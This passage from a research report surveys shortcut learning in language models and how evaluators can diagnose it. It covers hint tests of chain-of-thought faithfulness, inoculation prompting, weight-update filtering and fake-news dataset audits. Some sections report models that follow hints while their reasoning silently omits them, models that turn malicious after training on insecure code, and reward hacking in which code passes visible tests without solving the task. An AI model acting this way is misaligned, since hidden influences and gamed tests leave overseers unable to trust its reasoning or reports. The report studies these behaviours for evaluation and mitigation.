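As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 when only the hint is added, and 0.45 when only the trace is swapped. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so swapping the trace changes the probability more than adding the hint does. When the hint was the professor's opinion, all three small models showed a reliable indirect effect on all three datasets, even though the traces had been classed as silent. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was metadata that revealed the answer.

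So a reasoning trace that doesn't mention the hint can help produce the answer and still be a rationalisation. If the hint leads a model to write a one-sided case for option B, having that case in its context will make the model more likely to answer B, but the reader still won't learn why the model argued for B.

The judge used to identify traces that didn't mention the hint was also inaccurate. Of the traces it labeled as mentioning the hint, 36% actually did, and it found only 31% of all the traces that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and forgotten steps on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

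Barez and colleagues answer that hint tests may overstate the problem but that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous risk. The two sides disagree partly because they define "faithful" differently. Barez and colleagues count a trace as faithful only if it includes every critical cause of the answer, whereas Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as a separate matter. Both sides accept that a model's reasoning can omit a hint that changed its answer. For someone looking for shortcuts, that omission matters more than whether it is called unfaithful or incomplete.

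### What a silent trace proves

Suppose a model answers A without a hint and B with it, and its reasoning for B never mentions the hint. If the switch was not chance, the hint changed the answer, and an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed it. The omission doesn't show that the model did no reasoning or that it was concealing anything. Without the no-hint run for comparison, the evaluator couldn't even tell whether the hint had affected the answer, because a model that ignored the hint wouldn't mention it either.

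Examining a model's internal computation can sometimes show whether its stated reasoning is accurate in a single case. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues in which a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a value that would make the product 4.

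Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, look for a sign of shortcut reasoning that takes less work to measure. They cut a trace off after each step and measure how confident the model is in an answer, using the entropy of its probabilities for what comes next. Entropy is low when a few continuations have nearly all the probability. They count a trace as shortcut reasoning if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. In such traces, the model tended to be confident from the start, while in others its confidence grew with the steps.

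On mathematics problems with a professor's hint, this method detected shortcut reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B with an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found.) GPT-4o, which judged the text of the traces, scored 0.64. The gain is modest, and early confidence does not always indicate a shortcut. A model that knows the answer to an easy question will also settle on it early, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only hard questions for these tests.

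### Does deference to hints come from training?

An error that depends on the professor's supposed opinion is prompt-based, but the tendency to defer has to come from training. Which part of training produces it remains an open question. Ordinary text contains many examples of people deferring to experts, so a model could learn to do so in pre-training. Deferring can also be reasonable, because an expert's opinion is evidence, and a person unsure of the answer would give it some weight.

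Some evidence suggests that later training strengthens the tendency. Developers often tune a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers according to human preferences. Chua and Evans cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues in which the reward model for Claude 2 gave higher scores to answers that supported the user's opinion than to correct ones. Training on such scores rewards a chatbot for agreeing with the user. Giving the same hints to one model before and after this training would test the effect directly, but none of the hint studies above made that comparison.

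Training can teach a model to follow a new hint. In another experiment by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, each mathematics question was numbered with its own answer, a pattern that the original model did not detect. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its reward rose above that of a model trained on clean data, and its performance collapsed when the numbers were missing or misleading. Training created this shortcut, whereas the professor's hint worked on the same model without such training.

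Training may affect whether a model admits to following a hint, as well as whether it follows one. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that had both followed a hint, one admitting it and one not. It strongly preferred the responses that left the hint out, perhaps because "I should respect the professor's choice" reads like a poor reason. Training on scores like these would teach a model to leave such sentences out. GPT-4o was only a stand-in, since the researchers had no access to the reward models that developers used. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded right answers and ignored the reasoning, which might explain why it acknowledged the professor's influence far more often than DeepSeek-V3, at 59% against 7%. However, rewarding only the answer doesn't ensure that a model will admit to using hints. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded following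 hints, models learned to exploit the hints but, as Young reports, mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

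## Can instructions switch off a shortcut learned in training?

If the right instruction could stop a model from using any learned shortcut, an evaluator would have little reason to ask where the shortcut came from. Developers can give such an instruction at test time, when it can change which rule the model applies but not the weights, or during fine-tuning, when it can change what the weights store.

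### Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* introduces Shortcut Suite, a test collection that combines six kinds of cue with four ways of prompting. Three of the cues are the word-overlap rules from HANS. Each is tested on 3,000 examples and gives the wrong answer on half of them. The other three tests alter 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI items without changing the right answers. One adds an always-true negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. Another repeats a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, and the last rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

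The study tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and five open models. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step, and with three MultiNLI demonstrations or none. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight models and, for HANS, over the three rules.

| Test items | Direct | Direct, with demonstrations | Step by step | Step by step, with demonstrations |
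|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 57.8 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| HANS, overlap rules work | 76.7 | 88.8 | 73.6 | 81.8 |
| HANS, overlap rules fail | 52.0 | 38.9 | 57.2 | 46.4 |
| Negation added | 45.4 | 43.9 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| Phrase repeated | 48.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 53.5 |
| Bible style | 50.8 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 55.7 |

The study concludes that step-by-step prompting "notably reduces shortcut reliance", but the HANS results only weakly support this. Reasoning raised accuracy by about five points where the overlap rules fail and lowered it by three where they work. Overall accuracy was 64.4% for direct answers and 65.4% with reasoning. Demonstrations lowered accuracy where the rules fail and raised it where they work, both by much larger amounts, and overall accuracy was 63.8%. On average, the prompts mostly changed how readily the models answered "entailment" and hardly changed how well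 they distinguished entailment from non-entailment.

LLaMA2-Chat-13B shows this most clearly. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 0.8% to 41.7% on sentences where the constituent rule fails, an improvement the study highlights, but lowered it from 95.9% to 53.9% where the rule works. Its overall accuracy was about 48% with or without reasoning, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-4 did improve on this rule. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 94% where the rule fails and barely fell where the rule works. On the subsequence rule, however, reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 73.5% to 61.3% where the rule fails.

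Reasoning also raised scores on items with an added negation, but it raised scores on ordinary items by almost as much. The negation lowered the models' scores by about 12 points when they answered directly and by about 11 when they reasoned, so reasoning made them better at the task in general but not much less sensitive to the cue.

The effect of demonstrations depended on where they came from. In an experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the researchers replaced the MultiNLI demonstrations with examples from the same collection as the test items, which was HANS for the overlap rules. Accuracy on HANS was 63% without demonstrations, 59% with MultiNLI examples and 72% with HANS examples. The researchers say that even these closer examples did worse than none, but this is true of only two of their nine results, those for cases where the subsequence and constituent rules fail. Good demonstrations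 can therefore partly counteract a learned shortcut, though they may also simply show the model what kind of sentence to expect.

These models are now old, as are those in the next study, but its evidence for reasoning is better. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) used PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions in which a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. One version of the questions agrees with common sense, another swaps the contents to conflict with it, and a third replaces the names with strings such as "xvua". A model that reasons from the logic alone should do equally well on all three.

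| Model and prompt | Agrees with common sense (%) | Conflicts with it (%) | Nonsense names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 85.0 | 67.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 86.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step with examples | 86.5 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 83.5 | 61.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 87.0 | 74.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step with examples | 85.8 | 70.1 | 74.1 |

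Reasoning reduced GPT-4o's gap between the first two versions from 18 points to about 6 without lowering its score on the common-sense version. Adding examples brought the gap back up to 13 points. Nonsense names also helped when the models answered directly, as one would expect if familiar words had been triggering a learned association. But the models showed almost no gap on CLadder, a harder set of questions about cause and effect. Without reasoning, GPT-4o scored about 56% on every version, which is close to guessing, so the test had little chance of revealing a shortcut.

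### Telling the model about the cue during fine-tuning

None of these prompts specified which cue to ignore. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction aimed at a known cue. They compared giving it at test time with giving a quite different instruction during training.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentioned, such as food or service. Wichers and colleagues selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The model could therefore learn to give high ratings whenever it saw "ambiance". In the test reviews the link was reversed, so this rule lowered accuracy. (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) plants the same cue in 4,038 training reviews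 and tests it on 4,279 counter-examples.)

Wichers and colleagues added a sentence to every training prompt telling the model to expect the cue, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They left the sentence out at test time. They call this method inoculation prompting. Their bar charts show accuracies averaged over at least ten training runs.

| Instruction in training | Instruction at test time | Accuracy on the reversed reviews |
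|---|---|---|
| None | None | Well below that of a model trained without the planted link |
| None | Ratings run from 0 to 4 "regardless of category" | Only slightly different |
| Ambiance reviews have higher ratings | None | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
| Ambiance reviews have higher ratings | Ratings run from 0 to 4 "regardless of category" | Slightly better still with most training instructions |
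| Reviews about food, or about shoe size, have higher ratings | None | Much worse than when the instruction names ambiance |

The second row is the most direct test of whether an instruction can switch off this shortcut after training. The instruction had very little effect, even though it was the best of the test-time instructions Wichers and colleagues tried. They found the same weakness in another experiment, where a small model learned to agree with users because the users in its training data were always right. The best of seven warnings that the user might be wrong reduced the agreement only slightly. Telling the model during training that the user was correct worked better with most wordings. However, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", so the method can depend heavily on the exact wording.

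The inoculated review model could still use the cue after training. When Wichers and colleagues told it at test time that ambiance reviews have higher ratings, its accuracy fell, which they interpret as increased reliance on the cue. Its use of the cue now depended more on an instruction. By this report's definitions, training had turned part of a training-induced shortcut into something closer to a prompt-based one.

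### Why asking for a shortcut can weaken it

Anthropic, which published a summary of the work, attributes the effect to reduced optimisation pressure. If the instruction already makes the model behave as the training data reward, there is less pressure to change the weights to produce that behaviour.

The loss function shows how this could work. If the model gives the correct rating a probability of $p$, training pushes up its score for that rating with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose the correct rating for an ambiance review is 4, and the model gives it a probability of 0.3. The push is 0.7, but if the instruction raises the probability to 0.8, the push is only 0.2. The model can get the rest of the improvement by making better use of the review's text.

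Wichers and colleagues also sketch a simple model of the whole process. Let $T_0$ be how much the model relies on the cue before training, when the prompt is neutral, and $T_s$ how much it does so when the prompt contains the instruction $s$. Let $T^*$ be the amount of reliance that fits the training data best, and $k$ the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to neutral ones. After training with the instruction, the reliance on a neutral prompt is

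$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

With invented values of $T_0 = 0.1$, $T^* = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, an instruction that names the cue and raises reliance to $T_s = 0.7$ gives $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. An instruction about shoe size would leave $T_s$ at 0.1 and give $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. Training with a neutral prompt would give the full 0.9, because nothing needs to carry over from one prompt to another.

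The formula implies that the more an instruction makes an untrained model follow the cue, the better it should inoculate the model. The correlation between the two was 0.90 in the review experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three others, so an instruction's effect on an untrained model is a useful but unreliable guide to choosing instructions.

The shoe-size example also suggests that even an irrelevant instruction can reduce the behaviour if $k$ is below 1, because the model has learned to behave that way only when the instruction is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this conditionalisation and examines it in seven experimental set-ups. It reports that a fixed, arbitrary prompt used throughout training can keep learned traits from appearing when the prompt is absent, including traits the developer wanted the model to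 learn. Rewording the instruction many times during training brought the wanted trait back but also strengthened the unwanted one.

Conditionalisation probably doesn't fully explain the restaurant review results, because instructions about food and shoe size worked much less well than those about ambiance. *Inoculation Prompting*, a parallel study by Tan and colleagues with the same main title, also found a selective effect. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals. If it had simply learned to show all the trained behaviours only when given the instruction, it should have stopped using capitals too.

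### Changing what the model can learn from the data

Inoculation prompting requires someone to know the cue and describe it, while Gui and Ji's method, causality-aware post-training, only requires someone to decide what kind of information should not affect the answer. In their logic questions, the answer should depend on the structure of the argument and not on the events it describes, so GPT-4o-mini replaces each event with a symbol. For example, "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". The letters are assigned at random so that the model being trained cannot link a particular letter to an answer.

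In their notation, a question $X$ contains a logical structure $S$ and events $E$. Once the letters are random, the events carry no information about the answer $Y$, and the model's task becomes

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_s P(Y \mid s)\,P(s \mid X)$$

The model has to work out which structure the question has and then what follows from it. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen2.5-3B after Gui and Ji fine-tuned it on questions that agree with common sense and had it answer yes or no without written reasoning.

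| Training questions | Events in the questions | Agrees with common sense | Conflicts with it | Nonsense names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Original | 99.8 | 61.5 | 71.3 |
| 100 | Replaced by letters | 89.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| 90% of the set | Original | 100.0 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| 90% of the set | Replaced by letters | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

With more of the ordinary training data, accuracy on questions that conflict with common sense fell from 61.5% to 58.0%, although the model answered every question of the familiar kind correctly. Training on written reasoning as well as answers raised accuracy on the conflicting questions from 58.0% to 74.0%, still far below the 91.5% reached by replacing the events with letters and training without reasoning. Gui and Ji say that replacing the events never lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by more than about 3%, but with 100 training questions it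 lowered accuracy by nearly 11 points.

The method also replaces the events at test time, so the results come from two models combined, one of which removes the misleading words before the other answers. They don't show how the fine-tuned model would answer the original questions, so some of its earlier associations may still be in the weights. Matton and colleagues' method, which edits the cue in each test item, has the same limitation. Replacing words with letters also works only if the words are irrelevant. In a restaurant review, the words contain the opinion the model has to judge.

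Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to do without any description of the cue. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and records how the weights changed. For each adapted weight matrix, it finds the strongest single pattern in this change, which consists of an input direction $v$ and an output direction $u$. It then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again from the original one. This time, it removes that pattern from every training update $g$:

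$$g_{\text{new}} = g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top$$

where $\langle g, uv^\top \rangle$ measures how much of the pattern the update contains. Whatever the original model already stored along this direction stays in place, and fine-tuning can hardly add to it.

This helps only if the strongest pattern is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that it will be when the unwanted feature is the same in all the examples and surprising to the original model, while the task consists of many different parts. If the task contributes an average update of size $m$ spread over $r$ patterns, and the unwanted feature contributes one of size $a$, the match between the pattern found and the unwanted feature is at least

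$$1 - \frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}}$$

apart from an error that shrinks with more data. With $m/a = 0.1$ and $r = 25$, the match is at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect. With $m = a$ and $r = 4$, the formula guarantees nothing. A cue such as "not" in contradictions might well fall into the second case, since it occurs in only some of the examples and would hardly surprise a model that had read a lot of ordinary text.

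The experiments used data that fit the assumptions. One training set was insecure code that GPT-4o had written after being told to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would. Models fine-tuned on such code also start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as shortcut learning, because every example of the task comes with a malicious character. They point to earlier work by Betley and colleagues, in which the same sort of code did not have this effect when it was presented as teaching material. As with inoculation prompting, the context of the training examples changed what the model learned.

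| Training data | Unwanted effect, normal fine-tuning → GRASP | Performance on the task, normal fine-tuning → GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.0% misaligned answers | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% → 0.5% misaligned answers | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning posts about finance | 47.3% → 39.7% right-leaning answers | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

(The first two rows leave out incoherent answers. The task in each of them is to reproduce the flawed code or advice.)

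In the code experiment, GRASP also did better than a version that used labelled answers to find the unwanted direction. After two passes through the data, 3.3% of that version's answers were misaligned, compared with none for GRASP. But in the finance experiment, GRASP fell well short of restoring the original model's behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, the model gave 33.6% right-leaning answers and scored 1.69 for the content of its financial advice. GRASP undid just over half of the political shift, and the model's advice was still much worse than before fine-tuning.

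These tests measure whether a manner or attitude spreads to unrelated questions. Unlike the restaurant test, none of them reverses a cue within the task. The results are promising evidence that developers can keep some unwanted patterns out of the weights without naming them, but no one has tested whether GRASP would remove a shortcut like word overlap.

### Passing a coding test without solving the problem

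The same question arises in coding tests, where a program checks a model's code by running it on a few test cases. Code that produces the expected results for those cases passes, even if it would fail on any other input. The model can see the expected results, which serve as the cue. The shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, is to aim for those results instead of solving the problem.

Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B only on solutions that passed one visible test without properly solving the problem. They then checked its new solutions on that test and two hidden ones. Training without any special instruction taught the model to write code that passed only the visible test. When the training prompts openly asked for such code, a method called inoculation, the model later wrote it less often and solved more problems properly. All four inoculation instructions worked better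 than asking for a general solution at test time. With two of them, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although the training data contained no proper solutions. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

This experiment also raises a problem for the explanation based on optimisation pressure. Before training, none of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B write code of this kind, so they can't have made the training examples much easier to predict at the start. The model may have learned early in training to connect the instruction with the behaviour, or conditionalisation may explain more of the effect here. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the language C#, were much less effective, so the meaning of the instruction evidently mattered.

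Inoculation has drawbacks here too. A related model, Qwen 2.5 7B, became more likely to write such code when asked, and more likely to follow harmful requests in general. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Wichers and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but reward hacking is a particular concern in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own solutions and receives a reward for those that pass.

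A hidden test can miss a shortcut if the code that uses it happens to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this by giving models coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. A solution that follows the specification must fail, so a pass means the model satisfied the tests instead of the specification. The benchmark also varies the instructions, so evaluators can compare how often models pass under different wordings.

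How evaluators count runs in which a model cheats can matter as much as how often those runs occur. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In a June 2026 post, METR gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treats the runs in which the model cheated.

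Suppose a model cheats on 60% of impossible tasks under ordinary instructions, but on only 5% when told to stop and report any contradiction. The difference would show that the model can recognise at least some of the contradictions and act on them, so a lack of ability would not explain the 60% rate. It could also mean that the ordinary instructions were unclear and the model took passing the tests to be the real task. In that case, a careful programmer might have done the same on some of the problems.

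Despite the large effect of the wording, the tendency to cheat must come from training, because the ordinary instructions contain no demonstrations of cheating and no hint to cheat. The stricter wording suppresses the tendency only while it is in the prompt. The old behaviour would return if someone left the wording out or phrased it in a way that the model did not connect with the problem at hand. The 5% would therefore be a fair estimate of the risk for a system that always includes the strict instruction, but not for one whose users write their own prompts.

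## How can an evaluator find out which kind is at work?

A rule stored in the weights and a rule picked up from the prompt can produce the same wrong answers, so an evaluator can't tell from a single score where a shortcut comes from. The evaluator has to change one thing at a time and see whether the errors change. The steps below are ordered from least to most work. Checking the scoring comes first because a scoring error would distort every later comparison.

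| Step | Telling result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Compare full answers with the recorded scores** | The scores are right | A scoring error | Every explanation that involves the model |
| **2. Vary the template, keeping the items and demonstrations** | The errors persist | A quirk of one wording or layout | A stored rule, a rule from the demonstrations, or hard items |
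| **3. Swap or remove the demonstrations** | The errors persist | A rule that needs those demonstrations | A stored rule, or hard items |
| **4. Reverse the cue in the items, keeping the prompt** | The answers follow the cue | Hard items as the whole explanation | Whether the rule comes from the weights or the prompt |
| **5. Use fresh items or another dataset** | The same errors appear | Memory of the test items | Where the rule comes from |
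| **6. Retrain with the cue planted or removed** | The errors come and go with the cue | A source outside the manipulated training data | Whether a deployed model learned the rule the same way |

The opposite results are informative too. If the errors vanish at step 3, for example, they depended on the demonstrations. Partial-input tests, such as showing a model only the answer options, can help find a cue worth testing, but they don't show where a rule comes from.

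### Many templates and many runs

The first step can be as simple as reading a few dozen answers, or having a second model judge them, as Hua and colleagues did. The second step needs more than one or two rewordings of the prompt. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) calls for evaluations that use many prompts, which produce a spread of scores instead of a single score.

Suppose a model scores 62%, 70%, 71%, 73% and 74% with five templates. Its median is 71% and its range is 12 points. An evaluator who tested only one template could report a score as low as 62% or as high as 74%. With enough templates, an evaluator can also report quantiles, such as the accuracy that the model reaches or exceeds with 95% of them.

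Running 100 templates on 1,000 items takes 100,000 answers per model. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present PromptEval, a method that estimates the whole distribution of scores across templates, including its quantiles, from a limited number of evaluations. They used it to study 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. The estimate covers only the templates the evaluator supplies. If all 100 list the options with letters, even a perfect estimate won't show how a model scores without letters.

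An evaluator should compare templates by the accuracy gap between items where the cue helps and items where it misleads, because average accuracy can stay the same while this gap changes. If the gap stays between 18 and 22 points across 50 templates, the wording probably doesn't cause it. The demonstrations still might cause it if they were the same in every template. Tang and colleagues planted shortcuts in demonstrations, and these persisted across all four of their templates.

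Repeated sampling measures a different kind of variation, which is how much a model's answers differ when the prompt stays the same. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 225 safety prompts and repeated each one 20 to 100 times, depending on the temperature. For some prompts, models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, although the prompt and settings stayed the same.

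If a model fails on a prompt with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $N$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a prompt fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 14% with three runs and over 99% with 100. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples systematically underestimates the risk. This is true when counting the prompts that ever fail, but not when estimating the average failure rate, because one run on each of many prompts gives a noisy but unbiased estimate.

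Running each prompt several times helps separate a cue's effect from chance. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" in 11 of 20 runs when the hypothesis contains "not", and in 10 of 20 runs when an equivalent hypothesis avoids the word. The cue has made hardly any difference, but if each version were run only once, the two answers would differ about half the time. Repeating a prompt can't show whether a shortcut comes from the weights or the context, since both stay the same from run to run.

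### A worked example

Steps 3 and 4 are most useful together. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the suspected cue is the word "masterpiece". The cue helps in one set of reviews, where the positive reviews contain the word and the negative ones don't, and misleads in the other, where only the negative reviews contain it. Each set is half positive and half negative, so a general preference for "positive" cannot by itself create a gap in accuracy between them.

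The evaluator tests the model on both sets with a neutral prompt without demonstrations, and then again with demonstrations in which only the positive reviews contain "masterpiece".

| Prompt | Accuracy where the cue helps | Accuracy where it misleads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Demonstrations with the cue | 94% | 44% | 50 points |

The extra 30 points depend on the prompt, because the weights and the reviews are the same in both rows. Neither a stored rule alone nor a fixed difference in difficulty can explain the increase. To test whether the link between word and label caused it, the evaluator can use demonstrations in which "masterpiece" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. If the gap returns to about 20 points, the link caused the increase. If the gap stays near 50, something else about the demonstrations caused it.

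A simple model shows what the numbers could mean. Suppose the model follows the cue on a share $r$ of the reviews and judges the rest by their content, with accuracy $a$. If the two sets are equally hard,

$$\text{accuracy where the cue helps} = r + (1-r)a, \qquad \text{accuracy where it misleads} = (1-r)a$$

and the gap is exactly $r$. With the neutral prompt, $r$ is 0.20 and $a$ is $0.70/0.80$, or 87.5%. With the demonstrations, $r$ is 0.50 and $a$ is $0.44/0.50$, or 88%. On this account, the demonstrations made the model follow the word more often but didn't make it any worse at judging content. A test containing only reviews where the cue helps would have recorded an improvement, from 90% to 94%.

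The first 20 points may come from training, because the neutral prompt contains no demonstrations that could supply the rule. Before concluding this, the evaluator has to check that the gap persists with other neutral templates and that the misleading reviews aren't simply harder. They may well be, because a negative review that contains "masterpiece" might be sarcastic or praise the director's last film before condemning this one.

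To check, the evaluator can replace "masterpiece" with a neutral word, such as "film", and run the same reviews again. If accuracy is now 87% on the first set and 75% on the second, a gap of 12 points remains. Difficulty or some other cue accounts for those 12 points of the original 20, leaving eight that "masterpiece" could explain.

Even those eight points are hard to interpret, because "masterpiece" usually expresses praise and a careful reader would give it some weight. The 30 points from the demonstrations are also hard to interpret, because the demonstrations may have taught the model a new link or strengthened one it already had.

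An arbitrary cue avoids both problems. The evaluator can add a made-up word such as "velk" to the reviews. With the neutral prompt, this word should have almost no effect. In half of the prompts, the demonstrations link "velk" to positive reviews, and in the other half they link it to negative ones. If the model's errors reverse when the link does, the rule must come from the demonstrations. Because the cue is artificial, the result shows that a model can pick up a rule from its prompt but not how often ordinary demonstrations supply one.

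### Changing the cue in one item at a time

Editing the cue makes each item its own control, so the evaluator doesn't need two equally hard sets. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how well models simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, uses this method to calculate a flip rate, the share of items on which the predicted label changes when a shortcut feature is removed or altered. On one dataset, a Qwen model's flip rate was about 11% when all its weights were fine-tuned and zero when only its final classifying part was.

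A flip rate can be too high or too low as a measure of how much a model relies on a cue. Any edit may change an unstable model's answer, so the evaluator also needs a control edit that changes an unrelated word. The flip rate also doesn't count large effects that leave the label unchanged, such as when removing the cue lowers the probability of an answer from 95% to 60%.

Matton and colleagues measure the change in the model's log-odds instead. For $N$ items and two cue values $s$ and $s'$, the average shift is

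$$\Delta_{s,s'} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\operatorname{logit} M(x_{i,s}) - \operatorname{logit} M(x_{i,s'})\right]$$

where $x_{i,s}$ is item $i$ edited to have cue value $s$. The calculation needs no correct answers. In the earlier invented example, where "not" raised the probability of contradiction from about 44% to 75%, the shift is 1.35. Random changes in both directions tend to cancel in the average, whereas a flip rate counts all of them. But real effects that point in opposite directions cancel too, so an evaluator should look at the shifts on individual items as well.

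### Why a random split gives no warning

Developers often test a classifier on examples set aside at random from the training collection. A random split is a same-source test, so it preserves the link between cue and label, and a shortcut that worked in training still works in the test. Two audits of fake-news datasets show how misleading such a test can be. Their classifiers learned from labelled articles and used no demonstrations, so any shortcut they followed came from training.

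*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined ISOT, a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. All the real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the publisher's style without learning anything about whether a story is true. One classifier that saw only an article's subject label, such as "worldnews", had a perfect F1 score, because real and fake articles share no subject labels.

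Cleaning the data barely helped. Verma removed the name "Reuters" and the duplicate articles, which had put copies of 19% of the test articles into the training set. The F1 score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It was still 0.926 after Verma also removed the 1,000 most informative words, so the cue was spread throughout the writing style.

Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others. The table gives F1 scores for the best word-based classifier and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

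| Test articles | Word-based classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| New subjects | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New subjects, with the share of fake articles matched to the random split | 0.943 | 0.689 |

The second row exaggerates the loss, because only 12% of the articles on new subjects were fake, against 46% in the random split. The third row corrects for this and still shows a large fall for DistilBERT. The more capable model did better on the random split and worse on new subjects, even after the correction. DistilBERT's validation score, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, did not show this fall. The validation articles came from the training subjects, so the validation score was 0.9995 in the same experiment where the test score was 0.259.

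Testing on later articles isn't enough. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, scores hardly changed after the same correction, presumably because publishers kept their styles. The new subjects also differed in more than topic, because subject labels partly reflect where and when the articles were collected.

Three classifiers trained on ISOT did little better than chance at ranking fake statements above real ones in LIAR, an independent dataset of fact-checked political statements (AUC 0.54–0.57). All three were less accurate than always answering "real". This is consistent with a publisher shortcut, but LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415, so the change of format may have caused some of the errors.

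Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a more extreme failure in Urdu. In one dataset, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, scored an F1 of 0.929 on a random split of this dataset. On a second dataset, it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, although only half of them were, and its accuracy was 50.1%. (Haroon reports a macro-F1 of 0.005, but that figure fits the F1 score for real articles alone. The average over both labels would be about 0.34.)

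Haroon attributes the collapse to length. Articles in the second dataset average 160–170 words whether they are real or fake, so a model that treats long articles as fake would label nearly all of them fake. But the evidence is incomplete, because when Haroon cut every article in the first dataset to at most 50 words before training, the F1 score on that dataset fell only to 0.922. A model could therefore score well without relying on length, and the original model may have relied on something else, such as vocabulary.

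The shortened articles could still differ in length, and Haroon didn't use the second dataset to test the model trained on them. A more direct test, following step 4, would be to shorten the articles in the second dataset to about 35 words. If the original model then labelled most of them real, length would be the likely cause.

### Planting a cue and retraining

An evaluator who controls the training data can find out whether a cue in it causes the errors. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to give the last digit of the result of nested arithmetic expressions. They added a signal that matched the correct answer throughout training but did not reliably match it in the test. The shortcut rate is the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the signal. Si and colleagues made the same kind of count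 for each of their competing features.

One version of the model saw the complete written calculation, including the signal. The other saw only the part it was working on, which hid the signal. The table shows the results of four of the six experiments, in percent.

| Planted signal | Signal visible: accuracy with the link intact | Signal visible: accuracy with the link broken | Shortcut rate | Signal hidden: accuracy with the link broken |
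|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result from deep inside the calculation | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
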